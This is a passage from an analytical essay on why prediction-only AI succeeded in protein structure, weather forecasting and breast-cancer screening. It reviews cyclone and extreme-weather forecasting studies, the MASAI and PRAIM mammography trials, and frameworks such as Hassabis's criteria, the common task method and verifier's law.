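For each test year the developers trained the model only on data from earlier years, and they have published live forecasts since June 2025. A referee for *Nature*, which published the paper in August 2026, had independently checked live forecasts from the same line of models. In the *Peer Review File* the referee notes that live forecasting is much harder than the usual tests and that the model still outperformed existing ones on storm strength, but the referee also worried that the paper might suggest the problem was solved.

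The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says it helped the centre warn Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa, which intensified rapidly before landfall. Lowry reports that up to 6 September 2026 the model predicted storm paths better than every other publicly available model. Its five-day error was as much as 30% lower than that of the centre's official forecast, which human forecasters write. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and an author of the *Nature* paper. They are therefore not fully independent, but both sets of forecasts are public.

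In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm proves little, but this result is consistent with the season's averages.

The official forecasts still have some advantages. In 2026 the model only matched them on storm strength, and a weighted blend of several models did better than either. The model's forecasts can also jump from one run to the next, as they did at first for Hurricane Lowell, while human forecasters change theirs gradually because people plan evacuations around them.

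### Weather without precedent

A model trained only on past weather might fail in conditions unlike those in its training data. A warming climate makes such conditions more likely, and the difference from past records is far larger for projections of the climate decades ahead.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI weather models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used cases after 2017 that broke the local heat, cold and wind records in ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi underestimated how often records fell and by how much, compared with the physics-based model HRES, and their errors grew with the size of the new record. The team concluded that AI weather models are structurally weak at extrapolating.

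Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that this conclusion is too strong, because the design would make even a perfect forecast of the average look bad. Suppose the old record is 41 °C and tomorrow will be either 38 °C or 42 °C with equal probability. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40 °C. If a study examines only the days when the record was broken, this forecast is always 2 °C too low, and the study leaves out the days when it was 2 °C too high.

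Their own test used four AI ensembles and every case over land in 2022, whether or not a record was broken. They scored each forecast with the part of the continuous ranked probability score that lies beyond the 1979–2021 record, which penalizes both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, all four ensembles beat ECMWF's, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the margins shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the four were 16–19% better than ECMWF's, but the fourth, a reduced version of DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse.

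Many of these gains come from cases in which no record fell. ECMWF's ensemble gave far too much probability to extreme heat. Two days ahead, it predicted temperatures far beyond the old record about eight times as often as they occurred. About 99% of the two-day gain on heat records by DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 came from assigning less probability to records that didn't happen. Where a heat record did fall, WeatherNext 2's overall forecast was 3% worse than ECMWF's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it doesn't mean a model is better at predicting disasters. The most extreme comparisons also rely on very few events, with only 28 combinations of place and time for heat.

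The results also depend on the data used to score the forecasts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's own analysis, which is HRES's starting estimate, the three models trained only on ERA5 mostly lost their lead over HRES for heat at the old record, though they generally regained it for heat further above the record. Thermometer readings are a fairer test because neither the AI models nor the physics-based models produce them. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), AI models with extra training on ECMWF's analysis strongly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble when scored against weather stations, including on record-breaking events.

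However, most local records are not new to a model trained on the whole globe, because a temperature that England has never reached may be ordinary in Spain. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly. They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on data without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, then tested them on Category 5 storms. The model could not forecast these storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model showed some skill there, apparently because its training data included similar storms elsewhere.

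AI models can struggle with rare weather even when it is no stronger than past weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of cyclone paths from 2020 to 2024 were better than those of physics models overall but worse for storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Newer models forecast extremes better, partly because they predict a range of outcomes and partly because DeepMind added records of real storms. Neither change guarantees a good forecast of a storm stronger than any on record anywhere. A physics model is more trustworthy for such a storm because its equations don't change at the historical maximum.

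### What still depends on physics models

Most AI forecasts depend on a physics model for both their training archive and the starting conditions of each forecast. WeatherNext Cyclones starts from ECMWF's analysis, so each forecast arrives about six and a half hours after its start time. Physics models also still improve the final forecast. Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to the blends of models that US forecasters use cut the average error by 28% for cyclone paths but only 6% for strength. At longer range, the existing blend predicted strength better than the AI model alone.

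Mistakes in the archive can also pass into the forecasts. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes one that researchers found with the model. DeepMind's latest model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), depends less on the archive because it also trains on weather stations and satellite estimates of rain. It also takes recent satellite images as input, which lets it start a new forecast every hour. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a system that learns to estimate the starting state itself. Its 24-hour forecasts closely followed the recorded paths of 73 cyclones.

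Some researchers want to remove the physics model altogether. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) proposed training a network on observations alone. Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, presented Aardvark, an early system that turns observations into a forecast in one learned process. Working from observations is difficult because they are scattered and irregular, whereas reanalysis gives a value at every grid point. According to *OMG-HD* (2024), earlier systems either still used some data from physics models or failed to outperform those models.

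The most complete break from physics models so far is a regional forecasting system. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduces ObsCast, which uses no physics model in either training or forecasting. One network learns from weather stations to turn observations into a full grid, and another learns how the grid changes over time. Its developers report high skill and think that other organisations with enough regional data could do the same. ObsCast shows that a physics model is not strictly necessary where observations are plentiful. For tropical cyclones, Alet and colleagues judged in 2026 that systems that forecast directly from observations had not yet matched the best operational forecasts.

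## Does medical imaging really belong with the other two?

The recorded answers in medical imaging are less certain than a crystal structure or yesterday's temperature, and some take two years to arrive. Otherwise, imaging looks like the simplest of the three problems. The input is a picture, the output is a probability, and hospitals keep millions of old scans with records of what happened to the patients. Breast screening has also produced some of the best clinical evidence for prediction-only AI, including a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

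### Scoring a classifier

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The first layer slides small filters over the image, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge or a bright speck. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a score between 0 and 1. Supervised learning adjusts the filters to fit the labels on the training images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Vara MG, which its German maker developed on more than 2 million mammogram images. It scores each image from an examination, takes account of any earlier mammograms the woman has had, and gives the whole case one score.

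Somebody then has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering it raises sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, but reduces specificity, the share of healthy people not flagged.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the program has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 54 | 497 | 551 |
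| No alarm | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 551 alarms, 54 are right, or about one in ten. Perfect sensitivity would raise that only to 60 of 557, or 11%. When a disease is rare, small changes in specificity matter a great deal. Raising specificity to 98.5% here would cut the false alarms to 149, and more than a quarter of all alarms would then be right.

Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare programs without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose two women with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy women score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The program ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't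 depend on how common the disease is, so even a program with an excellent AUC can raise mostly false alarms when the disease is rare.

### Where the labels come from

The labels for Vara MG came from radiologists' reports, their marks on the images, biopsies and later screenings. A report is a doctor's opinion. A biopsy is better evidence because a pathologist examines the tissue, but doctors take one only after someone has found something suspicious. A "normal" label usually means that no radiologist saw a problem, so Vara's developers used each woman's next screening to confirm it.

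Labels of this kind bias tests against a model that disagrees with radiologists. Suppose a model flags an old scan that both radiologists cleared. The woman was never called back, so nobody knows whether she had a tumour. A test on old data will probably count the flag as a false alarm, even if the model was right. Eisemann and colleagues therefore prefer studies of live screening, in which doctors can follow up the model's alarms.

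Some of the missing answers come later, from interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts them at around 30% of cancers in screened women. Screening rounds are commonly about two years apart, so researchers can't finish scoring a screening program until roughly two years after the last scan.

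Even a label that arrives late may be impossible to predict from the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of the women. Better software may not solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared two versions of a commercial program that scores scans from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Unlike a protein's sequence, which largely determines its shape, a mammogram does not determine whether a woman will have a detectable tumour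 a year later.

A biopsy can correctly identify a cancer that would never have caused any harm. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis. The main suspected source is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have stayed inside a milk duct and may or may not spread. Doctors usually treat the DCIS they find, so they rarely learn which cases were harmless.

Overdiagnosis can make a screening programme look better than it is. Suppose a programme finds 50 of 60 dangerous cancers, a sensitivity of 83%. If it also finds 10 harmless ones, its sensitivity rises to 86%, or 60 out of 70. The extra detections don't benefit any of the women, and ten may have had treatment they didn't need.

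### The Swedish trial

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because it compares what happens to two similar groups of women. The first for AI in mammography was Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that it randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, and the program also helped them spot suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to call back.

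Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers wanted to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and they allowed it a rate up to 20% higher. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI met the standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference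 that could easily be due to chance. The press summary on ecancer, a cancer news site, overstates the result by saying that AI reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. These figures match the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI), so overdiagnosis could account for part of the gain. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening or later, and finding them sooner may help, but others might never have caused harm.

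Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although the trial was not designed to test these differences.

These results came out in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman's scan. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and the Norwegian researchers were already testing version 2.1. A weather model's developers can test a new version on last week's storms, but by the time a screening program's final results are published, its maker may have replaced it.

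### The German study and its followers

Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to call the woman back. The radiologists could choose whether to use Vara's software for each examination.

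The software used two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as normal. It applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these scans first, and an alert appeared only if they judged the scan clear. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The software gave no advice on the examinations in between.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6%, and called back slightly fewer women. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a gain of only about 8%. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists used Vara's software to read the scans it tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. That left the control group with a larger share of difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by comparing examinations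 with similar readers and similar AI tags. The correction seems reasonable, but the size of the benefit depends on it, and Vara researchers co-wrote the study.

The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses among women whose scans a radiologist had first judged clear. Radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 57% less reading. In the study, no radiologist skipped those scans.

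PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which about 0.6 was DCIS, so overdiagnosis is a stronger objection to its gain than to MASAI's. PRAIM's minimum follow-up was also only 200 days, too short to count interval cancers properly.

In ScreenTrustMRI, a newer trial in Sweden, an AI estimate of risk determined which women with clear mammograms should get an MRI scan, a more sensitive test. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was more than five times rarer among high-risk women who had the MRI. Because this figure describes women who actually had the scan, it may overstate the benefit. In an earlier Dutch trial, interval cancers fell by more than 80% among women who went for an MRI but by only 50% among all those invited. England started a trial in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women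 over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### When the hospital changes

A model that works in one hospital may do badly in another. Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. In one case, a program trained on one hospital's chest X-rays to detect pneumonia did substantially worse at another. Part of the drop was avoidable, but hospitals also use different equipment and record their data differently.

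One cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that accompanies a disease in its training data but isn't a sign of it. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from hospital X, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital Y, where 1% do. A model that learned only to tell the hospitals' images apart, perhaps from a corner marker or the look of the scanner, would give every patient at X a high score and every patient at Y a low one. Its AUC on the pooled data would be 0.78, which could be mistaken for skill at detecting pneumonia. Within either hospital it would be 0.5, no better than guessing. In a similar real error, a program mistook surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image.

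Tests on data from the training hospital can't expose such a shortcut, because the same clue appears in those data. Yet of the radiology products from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurred, dark or ambiguous images out of the training data, so models are trained on the easiest cases.

Computer-aided detection, an older generation of mammogram software, shows how misleading good test results can be. It did well in trials in the 1990s, American regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a large study of clinics between 1998 and 2002, those that adopted it took 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Doctors may also have trusted it too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists reading with the software caught barely half of the cancers,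 while others reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many seemed to assume that a film was clear if the software marked nothing.

That history is why Vara shows its alert only after the radiologist has made a judgement. MASAI and PRAIM are also much better evidence than anything the older software had, because they measured what happened in working clinics. PRAIM is the stronger of the two on transfer between sites, since it covered 12 sites and mammography machines from five manufacturers. The Norwegian study is also reassuring, because three commercial programs had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928 on data from Norway's screening programme, while a model trained on that programme's own data reached 0.925. If the commercial programs had lost much accuracy on unfamiliar scans, the local model should have beaten them.

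Mammography is unusually uniform, though. In Germany, every woman screened gets the same four views, and most are healthy. Ultrasound has no standard viewing angles, and emergency X-rays vary much more. OpenMIBOOD, a test suite available since 2025, scores medical imaging models on 14 collections of unfamiliar data, but Mousa notes that such testing has not become standard.

### Hinton's forecast

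In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

Ten years later there are more radiologists. The United States had 34,328 in practice in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, according to a Yale analysis covered in *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Relative to population, the number barely changed, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number had grown by about 10% over the last decade. New doctors are still choosing the field. AuntMinnie (2026) lists 1,083 places in the main entry route for diagnostic radiology this year,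 up from 997 in 2022, with 98% of them filled. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up about 9% in a year, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, though the survey included only about 177 radiologists.

AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton had meant only image analysis, and that he now considers his 2016 forecast wrong on timing but not on direction.

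The employment figures refute the advice to stop training radiologists, but they are weak evidence of how well AI reads scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, also pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation, so even a perfect program would not replace the doctor.

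Hinton's forecast looks better if it is judged only on reading images. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and called back 4% fewer women. A few products already work without a doctor. One of them, IDx-DR, screens adults for eye damage caused by diabetes using photographs of the retina, and refers the patient to a specialist if the image is too poor. American regulators call such software autonomous, but it doesn't choose any further steps, so it is still prediction-only.

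### Which features imaging has

Breast screening has a fixed kind of input, a narrow question and a huge number of past cases. It also has agreed metrics, sensitivity and specificity, but it is unclear what they should count, because detecting a harmless growth counts as a success and failing to detect an invisible tumour counts as a miss. Feedback is quick for the cancers that doctors confirm by biopsy and takes about two years for the others.

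Imaging also lacks a public archive on the scale of the Protein Data Bank. Alison Noble, who has worked on medical image analysis for nearly thirty years, explains in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* (2026) that researchers in the field mix public and private data. Some insist that every new method be tested on public data, but for new tasks there may be none. Noble calls the difficulty of getting approval to share data one of the greatest barriers to AI research in science. A blind contest like CASP is much harder to run when hospitals can't share their scans.

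Stability is the hardest feature to judge. The physics of X-rays doesn't change, but scanners, patients and hospital habits do. The good results come mostly from organised breast screening. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer together account for about 60% of American radiology models, but only a minority of the scans hospitals perform. Mammography therefore belongs with protein structure and weather, although its predictions are scored more slowly and with less certainty. Most of medical imaging has yet to show comparable results.

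## Which features do the three share, and what does each one do?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. His Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), lists three features that make a problem suitable for AI. The problem should have a massive combinatorial search space, meaning too many possible answers to try one by one. It should also have a clear objective, such as a score to maximise, and plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

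Protein structure prediction fits this list. Hassabis estimates that a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes. The biophysicist Tobin Sosnick, who co-supervised John Jumper's doctorate, goes through the same list in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*. He says the Protein Data Bank supplies the data, and comparing a prediction with the known structure gives an easy measure of success.

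The other two fields fit less well. A mammogram program returns one number between 0 and 1, so it has almost nothing to search. A global weather forecast contains millions of numbers, but GraphCast and physics models calculate the next state from the present one instead of searching possible forecasts for the best one. In an interview, Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis nevertheless counts weather among the problems with these characteristics. A huge search space explains why trying every answer fails, but not why prediction succeeds.

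AlphaGo also meets all three criteria, yet it is an agent. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, winning is a clear objective, and the program generated data by playing against itself. The lecture also mentions a DeepMind program that controls the superheated plasma in a fusion reactor by repeatedly adjusting the magnetic field. Data were scarce, so the team relied on a fast new simulator and reinforcement learning, according to an essay on AI in science by Google DeepMind (2024). Hassabis's criteria therefore identify problems that AI can learn to solve, but not which of those problems need an agent.

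### The common task method

Others credit how a field organises its research. In the mid-1980s the US government resumed funding for speech and language technology. Critics such as the engineer John Pierce had accused the field of attracting money by "glamour" and "deceit", so the funders wanted results that nobody could exaggerate. The linguist Mark Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, describes the arrangement they adopted, now known as the common task method.

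When a project began, its organisers published a detailed definition of the task, training data and the software that would score the results. They held back the test data, which a neutral government agency used to test everyone periodically. Some researchers complained that it was like being in first grade again. But the scoring software was public, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Error rates typically fell by a fixed percentage each year until they reached a floor that depended on the task and the quality of the data.

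In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho thinks that arrangements like this one, rather than any particular kind of neural network, produced most of the recent progress in AI. He names three practices: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on challenge problems with a public scoreboard. Fields with all three advance quickly, while those missing even one seem to advance notably more slowly. CASP is among his examples.

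Hidden test data held by an outside referee make it much harder for a team to overstate its accuracy by reporting only its best run. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network 1,000 times to fit the same noisy curve. The training data covered only the range from 20 to 40, while the test covered 0 to 50. Each run fitted the training data about equally well, but the error on the full range varied from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A team that scored itself and reported its best run would claim less than half of its typical error.

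Weather forecasting has something close to a common task. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) provides public data and open scoring code, with metrics that weather agencies already used. Rasp and colleagues name no single winner because, they argue, no set of metrics can fully describe a good forecast. They also point out that a test can easily favour one side. An AI model that starts from ERA5 at midnight benefits from observations made up to nine hours later, while a live forecast can use only those made up to three hours later. This advantage lowered GraphCast's root-mean-square error by up to 5%.

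Donoho's account can't fully explain the three successes, though it is persuasive about speed. CASP ran for years with little progress until researchers learned to use related sequences, and AI succeeded in breast screening without much of a common task.

### Checking answers cheaply

The AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to solve the task (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, 2025). Checking is easiest when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Wei's example of a task that is hard to check is inventing a diet. Anybody can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

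Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. This is hard to disprove, because anyone can call an unsolved task unsolvable. Wei observes that AI has solved most popular benchmarks so far, but also that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so this part of the evidence is weak. The reasoning behind the law is stronger. Quick, reliable checks let a network learn from a great many small corrections.

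Feedback during training can be immediate even when feedback on a new case is slow. Checking a newly predicted protein structure could mean a year of growing crystals, and checking a clear mammogram could mean waiting two years for the next one. Wei's idea of front-loading is that people can do research in advance that makes later checks easy, as a teacher does by writing an answer key before an exam. The structures in the Protein Data Bank were slow to produce, but a computer can compare a prediction with one of them almost instantly, and can do so again in every round of training. The same is true of a labeled mammogram from ten years ago.

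Andrej Karpathy, also an AI researcher, gives a version of the idea in *Verifiability* (2025) for AI that learns by practising. He says the AI must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each. Predictors need less, because a model can learn from the record of the weather in July 2022 even though nobody can restart that month's atmosphere and try something else.

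### Six features in three fields

Hassabis's criteria, the common task method and verifier's law overlap, and none was meant to explain when autonomy is unnecessary. The features they mention or imply include labels, an agreed metric and quick feedback. The table adds three more: regularities that hold in both old and new cases, a question fixed in advance, and an output that people already know how to use.

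| Feature | Protein structure | Weather | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels already collected | Yes: about 140,000 archive entries when training began | Yes: a reanalysis reaching back decades, though partly a physics model's output | Mostly: millions of old scans with outcomes, but many in private hands |
| Stable regularities | Yes: the forces don't change, and most proteins have relatives | Mostly: the physics is fixed, but a warming climate brings new extremes | Partly: scanners, patients and hospital habits vary |
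| Agreed metric | Yes: GDT_TS, in a blind contest | Yes: RMSE and CRPS, though no single number is enough | Partly: sensitivity and specificity in screening, with doubts about which cancers should count |
| Short feedback delay | By arrangement: the contest used structures already solved or nearly so | Yes: no longer than the forecast itself | Partly: weeks for a biopsy, about two years for a missed cancer |
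| Question fixed in advance | Yes: given this sequence, where are the atoms? | Yes: given the weather now, what comes next? | Yes, in screening: does this woman have cancer? |
| Output people know how to use | Yes: biologists already worked with experimental structures | Yes: forecasters already issued warnings from computer models | Yes, in screening: radiologists already decided whom to call back |

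Several popular explanations fail for at least one of the three fields. "Fixed physics", for example, fits weather best. The physics of X-rays is just as fixed, yet a pneumonia detector can fail at a different hospital. The physics of proteins also holds everywhere, but AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution and disregards some physics while building a structure. Sosnick explains that its amino acids start out as a "residue gas", moving independently as if no chain connected them, and only later join up. Real proteins can't do this, but it lets the program position the amino acids without the chain blocking their movement.

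Of the three fields, only weather fully meets the condition of quick feedback on new cases. The amount of data doesn't explain why all three suited prediction-only AI either. Hassabis says the roughly 150,000 known protein structures were "just about enough" for AlphaFold, and GraphCast learned from even fewer examples. Donoho's description of open competition fits proteins well, weather fairly well and imaging hardly at all.

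An agreed metric is nearly universal, but imaging is again the weakest case. An expert consortium reports in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that researchers often choose unsuitable metrics. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, add that most new medical AI methods never reach clinical practice, and blame this largely on poor testing. Breast screening may have done better partly because screening programmes had counted detected cancers, callbacks and interval cancers long before AI arrived.

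That leaves labels, a fixed question and a ready use, which all three fields have, at least in the parts of imaging where AI has done well. A ready use creates demand for predictions and determines how accurate they must be. According to Hassabis's lecture, experimenters needed protein models with an average error below about 1 Å, the width of an atom. The first AlphaFold beat every rival in 2018 but was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful, as DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli (2026) acknowledges in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. Once AlphaFold 2 reached the accuracy experimenters needed, biologists used its predictions directly in existing work. Sosnick mentions that researchers pieced together the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a large gateway in the wall of the cell nucleus, by fitting AlphaFold models into blurry experimental data.

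### What supervised learning takes as given

Supervised learning looks for a function f that turns an input x into an estimate of the answer y. With n recorded examples, the developer chooses f to minimise

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input in example i and yᵢ is its label. The loss measures how bad the estimate f(xᵢ) is when the right answer is yᵢ, and the formula averages it over all the examples. For GraphCast, x is a pair of weather snapshots, y is the next snapshot and the loss is the squared error. For a mammogram program, x is the image, y is whether the woman had cancer, and the loss could be the negative log likelihood.

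The only unknown in the formula is f. People must supply the inputs, the labels and the loss before the computer can start.

The choice of loss is part of defining the problem, because it determines which forecast is best. Suppose tomorrow's rainfall in a valley has five equally likely values: 0, 0, 0, 10 and 40 mm. If the loss is squared error, the best forecast is the average, 10 mm. If it is absolute error, the best forecast is the middle value, 0 mm. If each millimetre of underestimate counts nine times as much as a millimetre of overestimate, the best forecast is 40 mm. A hiker and a flood warden could reasonably want different forecasts, and rainfall data cannot settle which of them the model should serve. Weather models trained on squared error produce blurred forecasts because that loss favours the average of the possible outcomes.

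Suppose a researcher wants to know why some tumours stop responding to a drug. The input x might be the tumour's genes, its proteins, the timing of the doses or the bacteria in the patient's gut. The answer y might be a mutation, a change in which genes are active, or something nobody has described yet. No archive records the correct explanation for past patients. The loss is also unclear, because researchers could disagree about whether an explanation succeeds if it predicts relapse but suggests no treatment.

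The researcher also can't make these choices once and for all. An early experiment may show that genes explain little, which makes the proteins worth measuring. If xₜ is the t-th thing the researcher tests and yₜ is the result, the next test depends on everything so far:

xₜ₊₁ = g(x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ)

The function g is a strategy for choosing what to do next. Standard supervised learning has no g, because every x and y is collected before the fitting begins. In open-ended research, somebody has to supply g, and the results may also lead them to change what they are trying to explain. Hassabis said in the 2026 interview that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science" and that AI systems did not yet have the creativity for it. One test he suggests is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

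### Learnable is not the same as needing no agent

The six features help in two different ways. An agreed metric and quick feedback help any AI to learn, including an agent trained by trial and error. AlphaGo could improve over millions of games because each one ended in a clear win or loss. Agents have also done very well in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof without anyone knowing the proof beforehand. Stable regularities help any learner too, though an agent that can collect fresh data may cope better with change.

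Autonomy is unnecessary when the labels have already been collected, the question is fixed and people know how to use the output. Nobody then has to run experiments to get labels, decide what to ask after seeing the first results, or find out what the output is good for. Those are the steps an agent would otherwise take, so a single estimate is enough.

Where these features are missing, more work is needed after the prediction, but a person using a predictor could still do it. The features show how much work is left, but not whether people can do it quickly enough.

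Labels and a fixed question also help agents, so the division isn't absolute. Kohli describes a "specification problem" with AI agents that generate hypotheses. Unless scientists state the problem very precisely, the agent tends to find a solution that breaks an assumption they never wrote down. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an autonomous research system tested on finding the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to, using public data on 132 proteins. The system searches for solutions on its own, but people still decide what counts as a solution, and it needs a well-defined benchmark and known right answers to evaluate its work. Many systems that their makers call autonomous scientists may therefore be working on problems closer to AlphaFold's than the name suggests.

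All six features depend partly on human work. Google DeepMind's 2024 essay notes that a problem often suits AI in principle long before the necessary data exist, so researchers have to set it aside. It credits the quality of the Protein Data Bank partly to professional curators who set standards. Genetic sequences also have a public archive, but its standards are inconsistent, so researchers often have to reprocess the data before combining them. Decades of data from publicly funded fusion experiments remain unreleased.

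People can therefore give a problem these features on purpose. *The Little Scientist* recommends doing so across science, by turning research questions into tasks with structured data and a score. This would help both predictors and agents, but someone first has to work out which questions are worth asking and what to measure. Protein scientists did that work without any AI that could predict the answers, and they had been filling their archive for 47 years by the cut-off date for AlphaFold 2's training data.

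## What happened where these features were missing?

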